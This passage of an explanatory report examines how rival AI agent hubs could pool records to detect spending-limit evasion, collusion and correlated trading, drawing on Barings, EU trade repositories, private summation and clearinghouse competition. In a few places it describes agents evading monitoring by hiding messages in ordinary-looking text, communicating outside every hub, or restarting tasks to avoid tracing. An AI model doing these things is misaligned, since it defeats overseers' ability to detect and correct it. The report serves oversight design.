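| Harm | What one hub sees | Does detection need several hubs' records? |
|---|---|---|
| A forged credential | The credential | No |
| A payment above its own limit | The amount and the limit | No |
| Harmful instructions planted in a message | The text, if the hub may read it | No |
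| An operator that spends its full limit at every hub | A permitted amount | Yes |
| Two sellers at different hubs that fix prices | One seller's prices | Yes |
| Many agents that make the same trade at once | A surge in its own traffic | To measure the total, yes; to notice the surge, often not |

Collusion between sellers on different hubs is hard to detect from one hub's records. Suppose a seller at hub 1 raises its price from $10 to $12, and a rival at hub 2 does the same a minute later. Each hub records an ordinary price rise. Someone with both sets of records might find that the second seller has followed the first fifty times in a month. Even then, an investigator would have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a shared supplier whose prices keep changing.

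Correlated behaviour is easier to notice, as long as each hub has a fair sample of the agents involved. If 10,000 agents run on the same model and all sell an asset on the same piece of news, a hub with a quarter of them sees 2,500 sales and can tell that something unusual is happening, but not whether the total is 5,000 or 50,000. If most of these agents belong to one hub, the others may have no warning.

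Hubs could borrow Glasserman and colleagues' remedy and lower their alarm thresholds. Suppose each hub investigates any operator that makes more than 100 suspicious requests a day there. An operator that makes 240, split evenly over four hubs, makes 60 at each and sets off no alarm. If every hub lowers its threshold to 25, all four will catch it. But a hub will then also investigate an honest operator that makes 30 such requests a day there and none elsewhere, just as the higher margin also falls on firms that never split their positions.

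A complete record would still have limits. Reid and colleagues are concerned about agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. A hub could carry that text in full without detecting the hidden messages. Agents may also communicate outside every hub, and no combination of hub records would show those exchanges.

### Common identifiers

Before hubs can combine records, they have to identify which ones belong to the same operator. If an operator enrols as "X Foods" at one hub and "X Imports" at another, a search for either name finds only part of its business. SIMEX's combined account for Barings' customers was an extreme case of the same problem.

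Since the financial crisis, regulators have given companies in financial markets a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that stays the same across markets. Agent hubs could require such a code from every operator. A code for each agent would be less useful, since an operator can replace its agents at will. A fraudster could still register several companies and get a code for each, so whoever combines the records would also need to know who owns them.

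Tracing a chain across hubs requires a second identifier, for the task. The hub where a task starts could assign it a number, and each later hub could copy that number into its own records. An investigator could then rebuild the chain from several logs. An agent could avoid being traced by ending one task and starting another with a new number, but hubs could at least treat tasks without a stated origin as riskier.

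Common identifiers reduce privacy. If every hub uses the same code for an operator, any two hubs that exchange data can assemble a profile of the operator's suppliers, customers and prices. Hubs could instead each use a different code for the operator, and only a supervisor would hold the table linking the codes. Investigations would then depend on the supervisor, but competing hubs couldn't easily pool their customers' data for their own purposes.

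### Supervisors who collect from every hub

The United States already had something like this for futures when Barings failed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, collected reports on large traders across all the American exchanges. Kuprianov writes that these reports quickly showed that Barings had no significant positions on any of these exchanges. This worked even though the exchanges were rivals, because each reported to the same regulator. In March 1995 the CFTC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said she hoped other countries would also require firms to report large positions (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

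Exchanges in different countries had no common regulator, so they agreed to answer one another's questions. According to The Independent, an industry task force had proposed that when a trader was working between two exchanges, each should have confidential access to the other's information. In March 1996, 49 futures exchanges and clearing organisations signed a memorandum on sharing information, according to the CFTC. (FIA's *25 years ago, Barings offers a hard lesson in risk controls* (2020), an article from the futures industry's trade association, gives 48.) Their regulators signed a matching declaration. By 1997, 62 exchanges and clearing organisations had signed the memorandum, according to the CFTC (1997).

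Under these agreements, certain events that affect a firm's finances or positions prompt the exchanges to share information. They share it bilaterally, with one authority asking and another answering within the limits of its legal and contractual duties. This would probably have been enough in the Barings case, since SIMEX knew that the supposed offsetting position was in Osaka and needed only to ask. Bilateral requests work less well when nobody knows where to look. An operator that splits its spending evenly over twenty hubs may never trigger an event at any of them, so no hub has a reason to ask the others.

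A supervisor that receives records from every hub avoids this difficulty, but it needs authority over all the hubs, which may operate from many countries. It also needs the staff and software to use the records.

### Europe's trade repositories

Hubs could also send their records to a shared repository. The United States requires swaps to be reported to such repositories, and Glasserman and colleagues suggest that a clearinghouse could compare a firm's position with the total recorded there. If a firm holds 25 units of a contract at one clearinghouse and the market total is 30, it can hold at most 5 elsewhere.

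Europe's version is a harder test because, since February 2014, EU law has required both sides of a derivatives contract to report it to a trade repository, a company that keeps such records for supervisors. The two sides may use different repositories, so the repositories must compare their data. Each report includes both parties' legal entity identifiers and a code for the trade. The repositories can pair two reports only if both firms used the same code. In the early years many firms didn't, often because each side had made up its own code or neither had sent the other a code in time.

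Regulators revised the rules several times. From November 2017, the rules set out which firm must create the code if the two can't agree. In June 2020, financial firms became responsible for reporting privately traded contracts on behalf of their smaller non-financial customers, so one firm filled in both reports. New standards in April 2024 required a common format and many more details.

Progress was slow. ESMA estimated that in 2021, seven years after reporting began, the repositories could pair about 60% of open contracts, which left around 20 million unpaired. The reporting firms were regulated, already had identifiers and faced penalties for poor reports. The figure predates the 2024 standards, so it does not show how well those have worked.

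Matching failures would compound along a chain. A five-step chain has four joins between steps. If a repository could match each join 60% of the time, independently, it would rebuild only 13% of such chains in full. At 95%, it would rebuild 81%. Even 13% is far better than the 0.4% that four equal hubs would see separately, though slightly worse than the 17% with a dominant hub.

Agent hubs might match a higher share of their records than the European repositories did. Banks often had to settle on a code after agreeing on a trade, whereas software can attach a task number to the first message and copy it automatically to later ones. Hubs would also have fewer old systems to adapt. But a swap is a standard contract with known fields, while two hubs might describe the same agent's action quite differently. If hub 1 records "storage booked" and hub 2 records "offer accepted", a shared number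 shows that the entries are related but not whether they agree.

### Totals without the records

Competitors may refuse to put their records in a common store, but for some purposes they don't need one. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes how several firms can calculate a total without a trusted outsider, while each keeps its own number secret.

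Their numerical example also applies to an operator with a $5,000 limit. Suppose operator X has spent $1,000 at hub 1, $2,000 at hub 2 and $3,000 at hub 3. Each hub has a record of only its own figure, so none can detect that X's $6,000 total exceeds the limit.

First, each hub privately sends a random number between zero and $30,000 to each of the others. Then it takes X's spending, adds the random numbers it has received and subtracts those it has sent. If the result is below zero or above $30,000, the hub adds or subtracts $30,000 until it is within that range, as a clock returns to zero after twelve hours. Finally, it publishes the result. The amounts here are in thousands of dollars.

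| | Hub 1 | Hub 2 | Hub 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's spending (secret) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Random numbers received | 11 and 3 | 14 and 29 | 21 and 23 |
| Random numbers sent | 14 and 21 | 11 and 23 | 3 and 29 |
| Result | −20 | 11 | 15 |
| Published number | 10 | 11 | 15 |

The published numbers add up to 36. Subtracting 30 to bring the sum back into the range leaves 6, so X has spent $6,000. The total is right because each random number is added once and subtracted once. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the parties follow the procedure, they learn nothing about one another's figures beyond what they can infer from the total.

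The method needs at least three hubs. With two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Three hubs have the same problem if two of them cooperate: hubs 1 and 2 could pool their figures of $1,000 and $2,000 and subtract them from the total to find that X spent $3,000 at hub 3. The proof also assumes that every hub follows the procedure. The hubs still need a common identifier to ensure that they are all counting the same operator.

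Abbe and colleagues tried the method on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The combined figure matched the true total in every quarter, as the arithmetic guarantees. The data were already public, so the test doesn't show whether banks would submit figures they wanted to hide. Abbe and colleagues say the calculation is extremely fast even with several thousand participants, and that running it twice gives a measure of how concentrated a market is. A related procedure measures whether firms' holdings tend to move together, which could help hubs look for correlated behaviour among agents.

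The calculation can't detect false inputs. Abbe and colleagues expect firms to be honest anyway, because the main reason to conceal a number disappears when nobody else can see it. That is plausible for a bank contributing to an industry-wide average, but less so for a hub reporting on its own customer. If X brings hub 3 a lot of business, and a high total would force every hub to cut X off, hub 3 gains by reporting $1,000 instead of $3,000. SIMEX's leniency towards Barings suggests this temptation is real. Hubs would need audits, as Abbe and colleagues acknowledge financial firms would.

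A total also isn't enough to reconstruct a chain or identify the two sellers in a price-fixing scheme, because both require comparing individual records. Private totals are therefore best suited to spending limits, large positions and market-wide measures, which require only the sum.

### Seeing in time to act

European firms must report a derivatives trade by the end of the next working day. That is quick enough for a supervisor studying how risk builds up over months. But an agent that takes 600 actions a minute can take 864,000 in a day. A report on the same schedule would help establish who should pay and whether to revoke the agent's permission, but it would come too late to prevent the actions.

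Even human traders can lose money faster than reports reveal it. Barings' hidden losses grew from a little over £200 million at the end of 1994 to about four times that two months later, and a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that statistical reports generally don't give effective early warning of this kind of loss. It wanted supervisors to examine how banks measure and control their risks instead. The equivalent for agents would be to inspect an operator's spending controls before it joins a hub, as well as its spending afterwards.

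To stop a breach, hubs need the combined figure before they approve an action. They could run the private calculation each time, but with four hubs every run takes 12 private numbers and four published ones, or 9,600 numbers a minute for one agent acting ten times a second. A cheaper method is to count occasionally and leave a margin of safety between counts. If X's limit is L, its total at the last count was T, and there are H hubs, each hub can safely approve further spending of

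(L − T)/H

before the next count. With a limit of $5,000, a last total of $3,000 and four hubs, each can approve another $500 without asking the others. Even if X spends the full $500 at all four, it only reaches its limit. A request for $900 at one hub would need a live check. Most small purchases would go through at once, and the checks would become more frequent as X approached its limit.

No similar shortcut exists for collusion or for many kinds of harmful chain, because the pattern appears only after most of the actions have happened. Hubs can only make the damage easier to undo, for example by holding large payments for a day while someone compares the records. That would work for a warehouse booking or a shipment of laptop chargers, but it wouldn't help a customer whose file an agent has already copied and sent elsewhere.

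## How rival hubs compete on price and safety standards

CME began competing with LCH to clear US dollar interest-rate swaps in 2010. Both loosened their margin rules over the following years, and most clients' business still ended up at LCH. Competition gave firms a choice and reduced some of their costs, but identical swaps came to have different prices at the two clearinghouses. A similar contest is starting in US government debt, where the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) was the only authorised clearinghouse until late 2025.

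### What rivals can offer

Liang and Zhu (2025, updated February 2026) argue in *Clearing the Path for Treasury Market Resilience* that several clearinghouses would offer a wider range of services and make the Treasury market less dependent on one firm's systems. Zhu ran the trading and markets division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, when the SEC adopted the rule that will require clearing for more Treasury trades. Liang was then a senior Treasury official.

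The services differ in ways that matter to users. Money market funds lend cash and prefer not to post margin, so FICC now offers them a service in which it instead takes a claim on the securities they receive from borrowers. Pielichata (2025), in *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval*, reported that FICC was improving its services just as CME won approval to compete with it. The threat of competition may have encouraged these improvements, but the coming rule gave FICC a reason to prepare anyway.

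According to the Chicago Fed's *Central Clearing Mandates and Market Power* (2026), people in the industry consider clearing fees small compared with the cost of collateral. A clearinghouse that wants to compete on price therefore has to reduce the margin its participants post. It can do this without weakening its defences by netting more of their positions, or it can accept weaker defences and ask for less protection against the same risk.

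A second clearinghouse is also a limited fallback because, as with Europe's linked clearinghouses, only firms that already belong to it could switch quickly. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee (TBAC), a group of market participants that advises the US Treasury, reviewed preparations for the new rule in May 2026. TBAC's *Central Clearing Implementation* (2026) lists as unresolved what firms should do if a clearinghouse outage stops their trades from clearing.

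### Why netting favours the largest hub

Splitting trades between hubs raises the total margin a participant must post, because positions at different hubs can't be netted against each other. Each participant can limit this increase by sending its next trade to the hub where it already has the most business. Suppose a dealer has 90 contracts at hub 1 and ten at hub 2, all independent and equally risky, and both hubs set margin in proportion to the standard deviation of the dealer's total position there. In units of one contract's margin, the dealer posts √90, or 9.49, at hub 1 and √10, or 3.16, at hub 2. One more contract adds 0.05 at hub 1 but 0.15 at hub 2, so hub 2 would have to cut its margin rates by about two-thirds to match hub 1.

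Hub 1's advantage grows as contracts move to it. A dealer whose contracts are all in the same direction has less reason to move them there, because they don't cancel each other out. Some clearinghouses also put steep charges on large positions, which encourages such a dealer to split its contracts between hubs.

The clearinghouse LCH began clearing interest-rate swaps between dealers in 1999. Its rival CME entered the market in October 2010, after Congress passed a law that would make clearing compulsory, and at first gained more business from dealers' clients than LCH did. But LCH has dominated client business since 2016, and by 2024 it had more than 80% of the two clearinghouses' combined total. Its share was around $30 trillion, measured by the face amounts used to calculate the swaps' payments. The Chicago Fed suggests that clearing may be a natural monopoly, a business in which one firm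 can serve the whole market at a lower average cost than several.

The swap market fits that description only in part. LCH had more than a decade's head start among dealers, so netting may not explain all of its market share. CME also kept some of its clients, probably because it could offset their swaps against the interest-rate futures they already held there. A smaller clearinghouse can survive if it clears something the larger one doesn't.

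### The price gap between CME and LCH

Two swaps with the same terms can have different fixed rates because one clears at CME and the other at LCH. Traders measure the gap in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In these figures from the Chicago Fed, a positive gap means the fixed rate is higher at CME.

| Date | Length of swap | Gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2015 | 30 years | About 0.15 |
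| Mid-2018, the peak | Ten years | About 3.5 |
| April 2020 | Ten years | Below zero |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | Ten years | Between 0.40 and 1.15 |
| 31 March 2026 | Ten years | 0.85 |

In March 2026, a client that paid the fixed rate on a $100 million swap at CME paid an extra $8,500 a year because of the gap. At the gap's peak, the client would have paid an extra $35,000 a year.

The Chicago Fed attributes the gap mainly to collateral, citing *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation*, a 2019 paper by Benos, Huang, Menkveld and Vasios. Suppose a client agrees to pay a dealer a fixed rate for ten years on $100 million, and the swap clears at CME. The dealer hedges by paying a fixed rate to another dealer through LCH. Gains on one swap offset losses on the other, but each clearinghouse sees only one swap and requires margin on it. Under a simplified version of each clearinghouse's method, the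 dealer would post $3.2 million at CME and $3.6 million at LCH. At a single clearinghouse, the two swaps would cancel and need almost no margin.

If funding the $6.8 million costs the dealer 0.5% a year (an invented rate), it must recover $34,000 a year, or 3.4 basis points, which it can do by charging the client a higher fixed rate. But if another client wants the opposite swap at CME, the dealer can net the two there and has no extra cost to pass on. The gap therefore depends on how unbalanced clients' demand is at each clearinghouse, which helps explain why it moves so much and once changed sign.

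Multiplying the gap by all the swaps at CME would overstate the cost of fragmentation. A client that receives the fixed rate gains from a higher rate at CME, so part of the gap is a transfer from some clients to others. The cost to the market as a whole is that of funding collateral that a single clearinghouse would not have required.

### Competition over margin

Before CME entered the market, LCH set margin on swaps to cover the worst loss in its historical data. It assumed that closing a failed participant's own positions would take five days and closing its clients' positions would take seven. CME started with five days for both. If price changes are independent from day to day, the shorter period alone reduces margin on clients' positions by about 15%. In August 2011 CME adopted a 99.7% standard, which sets margin at a level that losses should exceed only 0.3% of the time. LCH later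 moved to 99.7% too, but it set margin at the average of the losses beyond that level.

The Chicago Fed applied the three methods to 1,000 five-day changes in the ten-year swap rate.

| Method | Margin on a $100 million swap |
|---|---|
| Worst loss in the data (LCH's earlier standard) | $4.14 million |
| Average loss beyond the 99.7% point (LCH's later standard) | $3.63 million |
| Loss at the 99.7% point (CME's standard) | $3.18 million |

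In this example, LCH's change reduced margin by 12%, and CME's margin is 23% below LCH's original. Real models add further charges, so actual margins are usually higher.

These changes are consistent with the fear that rivals will undercut each other on safety, but they don't show that margin became too low. Both clearinghouses stayed above the minimum set by their American regulator, the CFTC, and LCH's original standard may have been stricter than necessary. Both also took on many new clients in the same years, so competition may not have been the only reason for the changes.

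Santos and Scheinkman argued in *Competition among Exchanges* (2001) that competition need not lead to too little collateral. One reason to expect this is that firms choosing a clearinghouse want it to pay what it owes them as well as save them money. Suppose a cut in margin saves participants $5,000 a year in funding but adds $8,000 a year to expected default losses. If participants bear all the added losses, they will prefer a rival that keeps the higher margin. If half fall on taxpayers or other markets, participants lose only $4,000 and will prefer the cut.

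Participants must also be able to judge the risk. In the model by Glasserman and colleagues described earlier, business moves to the clearinghouse with the lower estimate of risk, even if that estimate is wrong. In the swaps market, however, LCH required more margin on each contract and still won most of the clients, because it could net more contracts against one another. A dominant hub can therefore set stricter standards than its rivals and still attract clients, while a small hub has more reason to relax its standards.

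### Three clearinghouses for US Treasuries

The SEC's rule requires firms to clear many cash trades (outright purchases and sales of Treasuries) from 31 December 2026 and repos (in effect, loans secured by Treasuries) from 30 June 2027. Before the rule, firms cleared about 25% of cash trades and 45% of repos. The Chicago Fed reports that these shares should reach roughly 65% and 77%. On 30 October 2026 the SEC (2026) exempted certain repos between affiliated firms and certain repos with parties outside the United States, so the final share of repos cleared may differ from that estimate.

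| Clearinghouse | Status on 1 December 2026 | What it offers that could attract business |
|---|---|---|
| FICC | Has cleared Treasuries since 1986 and still clears most of the volume | The largest pool of repos, and lower margin for firms with futures at CME |
| ICE Clear Credit | Approved in January 2026, with a service open since February | Can set margin on the net position of a member's clients |
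| CME Securities Clearing | Approved in December 2025, with a launch planned for 7 December 2026 | Offsets against futures at its sister clearinghouse |

The volume of Treasuries that ICE clears is uncertain. The DESK's *US Treasury clearing readiness assessed* (2026) reports that ICE's Treasury clearing service went live in February. But the CFTC's *Order Providing Exemptive Relief to Facilitate Cross-Margining of Customer Positions* (2026) states that neither ICE nor CME's new clearinghouse was actively clearing Treasuries on 15 April. These could both be true if ICE had opened its service but had no trades yet.

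CME first planned to launch in the second quarter of 2026, then in the third, according to Finance Magnates' *CME to Launch Treasury Clearing Weeks Before SEC Mandate Takes Effect* (2026). In September, CME Group (2026) set a date of 7 December, subject to regulatory approval. The date still stood on 1 December, according to tradingcenter.it's *CME, via libera SEC al cross-margining sui Treasury* (2026).

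That would give CME 24 days before the deadline for cash trades. Most firms have prepared to meet it through FICC. In a FICC survey reported by The DESK in mid-2026, 79% of responding members already had the FICC accounts they needed. A firm that has just paid lawyers and programmers to connect to FICC will want a good reason to pay them again, so the mandate may strengthen FICC even though it attracted the rivals.

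Bank of America analysts quoted in Barnes's *Competition in US Treasury clearing could sustain vicious exchange battle* pointed out that ICE clears hardly any other products tied to US interest rates, so it has little to offset Treasuries against. ICE's more flexible client margin could still appeal to dealers. If one client of a dealer lends $100 million and another borrows $100 million on matching terms, ICE can set the dealer's initial margin on the difference. But the dealer then bears more of the loss if a client that hasn't posted full margin defaults.

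### Whether new clearinghouses add netting

TBAC believes that CME and ICE could bring more netting benefits and capacity, but Glenn Handley, a consultant quoted in The DESK, warns that netting will collapse if borrowers and lenders choose different clearinghouses. Who is right depends on which trades the new clearinghouses attract.

Netting matters to dealers partly because of accounting. Suppose a dealer borrows $100 million from a money market fund in one repo and lends it to a hedge fund in another. Without clearing, the dealer's balance sheet grows by $100 million, and banking rules require it to hold capital against that growth even though the loans are very safe. If both repos clear at the same place and end on the same day, they offset and the balance sheet doesn't grow. Current Federal Reserve rules don't allow the offset if one repo clears at FICC and the other at CME.

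Liang and Zhu estimate how much clearing could increase netting. On 31 December 2025 the primary dealers, which trade directly with the Federal Reserve, were lending $2,906 billion through Treasury repos and borrowing $3,167 billion. If every repo were cleared and the end dates matched, the dealers could net up to $2,906 billion. The repos already cleared allowed at most $1,241 billion of netting, which is $1,665 billion less. Liang and Zhu subtract about $300 billion for repos between firms in the same banking group, which never appear on the group's balance sheet, and conclude that netting could rise by up to $1.3 trillion.

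This estimate doesn't divide the trades between clearinghouses. If dealers did all their borrowing at FICC but a fifth of their lending at CME, the $581 billion of loans at CME would have no borrowing to offset them. The maximum netting, before the $300 billion adjustment, would fall from $2,906 billion to $2,325 billion. If a fifth of the borrowing also moved to CME, the maximum wouldn't fall. On these figures, about 57% of the lending and none of the borrowing would have to move before netting fell to its level at the end of 2025. So netting "collapses," as Handley puts it, only if lenders and borrowers are almost completely separated.

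A partial separation of lenders and borrowers is quite possible. Liang and Zhu cite data from FICC's main client service for 2020 to mid-2024, when money market funds accounted for 66% of clients' lending and hedge funds for 78% of their borrowing. The Chicago Fed expects that hedge funds with futures at CME may want to clear their repos there too, while money market funds may stay at FICC. Dealers would be left with unmatched positions at both, as they were in swaps, and could pass on the cost through a new price gap between the two. The gap should be very small for cash trades, which usually settle the next day, but it could matter for repos that last for weeks.

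Dealers could limit the problem by joining every clearinghouse and steering matching trades to the same one, as Liang and Zhu suggest. But clients would have to agree, and a fund with accounts at only one clearinghouse can't clear trades at another.

TBAC's optimism is more plausible for trades that don't clear today, and for pairs of Treasuries and futures that no clearinghouse has offset before. Funds could also offset more of their trades if they cleared them all through one firm. In nearly all cleared repos, the dealer that makes the trade also clears it, so a fund that trades with five dealers has its positions in five places. CME and ICE both promote clearing through a single firm, but the necessary contracts and credit checks were still incomplete in 2026.

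### Cross-margining between FICC and CME

FICC and CME already cooperate while competing. Since 2004 they have had a cross-margining arrangement, which reduces a participant's margin when its Treasuries at FICC offset its futures at CME. In an April notice, the SEC (2026) gives the example of a firm that buys a debt security and contracts to sell it later, two positions that are unlikely to lose value together in normal markets.

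In an example from CME that the CFTC cites, two clearinghouses each calculate margin for the combined positions with their own model and work out the percentage saved. Both then reduce the margin they would have charged separately by the smaller percentage.

| | CME ($ million) | FICC ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without the arrangement | 174.00 | 169.24 | 343.24 |
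| Saving under each clearinghouse's model | 81.1% | 80% | |
| Margin after an 80% reduction at both | 34.80 | 33.85 | 68.65 |

This arrangement only partly links the clearinghouses. The Treasuries stay at FICC and the futures at CME, and each clearinghouse holds its own share of the margin. A participant of one can't trade with a participant of the other. It must belong to both, have an affiliate that does, or use a broker that does. The arrangement also doesn't let a dealer offset, on its balance sheet, a repo at FICC against one at CME's new clearinghouse.

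Cross-margining does expose the two clearinghouses to each other. Suppose the firm in the table fails, and closing its positions loses $60 million on the futures and gains $50 million on the Treasuries. CME holds only $34.8 million of margin, so it is $25.2 million short, while FICC has more than it needs. Each clearinghouse therefore guarantees the firm's obligations to the other, so FICC's surplus can cover CME's shortfall. But if the positions didn't offset each other as usual and the Treasuries lost $10 million too, the combined loss of $70 million would exceed all the margin. Without cross-margining, the firm would have posted almost five times that amount in margin.

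The SEC says only clearing members could use DTCC and CME's cross-margining arrangement until April 2026. Lambert reported in *DTCC, CME Get Regulatory Nod to Expand Cross Margining* (2026) that it would open to certain brokers' clients on 30 April. Liang and Zhu expect this to use collateral more efficiently but also increase borrowing across the financial system, since clients can hold larger positions with the same money.

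The arrangement also weakens the case for switching to CME's new clearinghouse. A hedge fund can already keep its Treasuries at FICC and have them offset its futures at CME. The new clearinghouse will have a similar arrangement with its sister company, which the SEC approved on 27 November, but it will cover only members' own positions at first, according to an August notice from the SEC (2026). Until CME extends it to clients, they will be able to get the offset through FICC but not through CME's own clearinghouse. CME Group says it will keep the partnership with FICC alongside the new business.

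### What agent hubs would need to compete in the same way

Netting would concentrate traffic only at agent hubs that handle debts, but other forces could do so at any kind of hub. Operators will want to join the hub where most of their partners already are, and they may not want to move an agent with a good record to a hub where it would have to start again. If hub 1 requires $500 in collateral from an agent with two years of reliable work, and hub 2 requires $2,000 because it can't see that work, hub 2 will struggle to attract the agent even with lower fees. Rivals could compete on more equal terms if agents could take verified records with them.

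Hubs that hold collateral could copy the arrangement between FICC and CME. An operator that owes $50,000 at one hub and is owed $40,000 at another could post less collateral at the first, as long as the second agreed to hand over the $40,000 if the operator failed. The hubs would need to trust each other's records and agree on when a debt is final.

Hubs would compete differently on safety standards than on price, because an agent hub protects its users largely by checking who may join. A hub that approves operators in an hour will attract some who would otherwise wait two days for a more careful rival. Its users may still prefer the careful hub if they bear the losses from fraud. But when hubs are linked, weak checks at one also harm users of the others, so the careless hub keeps the extra business and bears only part of the losses. Linked hubs would need to charge one another for such losses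 or agree on a minimum standard.

A minimum standard for admitting members would be harder to enforce than a minimum margin. A clearinghouse can compare its margin with actual price changes every day and count how often it fell short, but a hub may not learn for months that it admitted a fraudster. A supervisor could test hubs by sending each the same 100 applications, 20 with forged company records, and publishing how many forgeries each hub accepted and how many honest applicants it turned away. Membership figures can't replace this test. Nobody can tell from Visa's count of more than 175 issuers in its agent programme, for instance, how many applicants it refused or what it checked.
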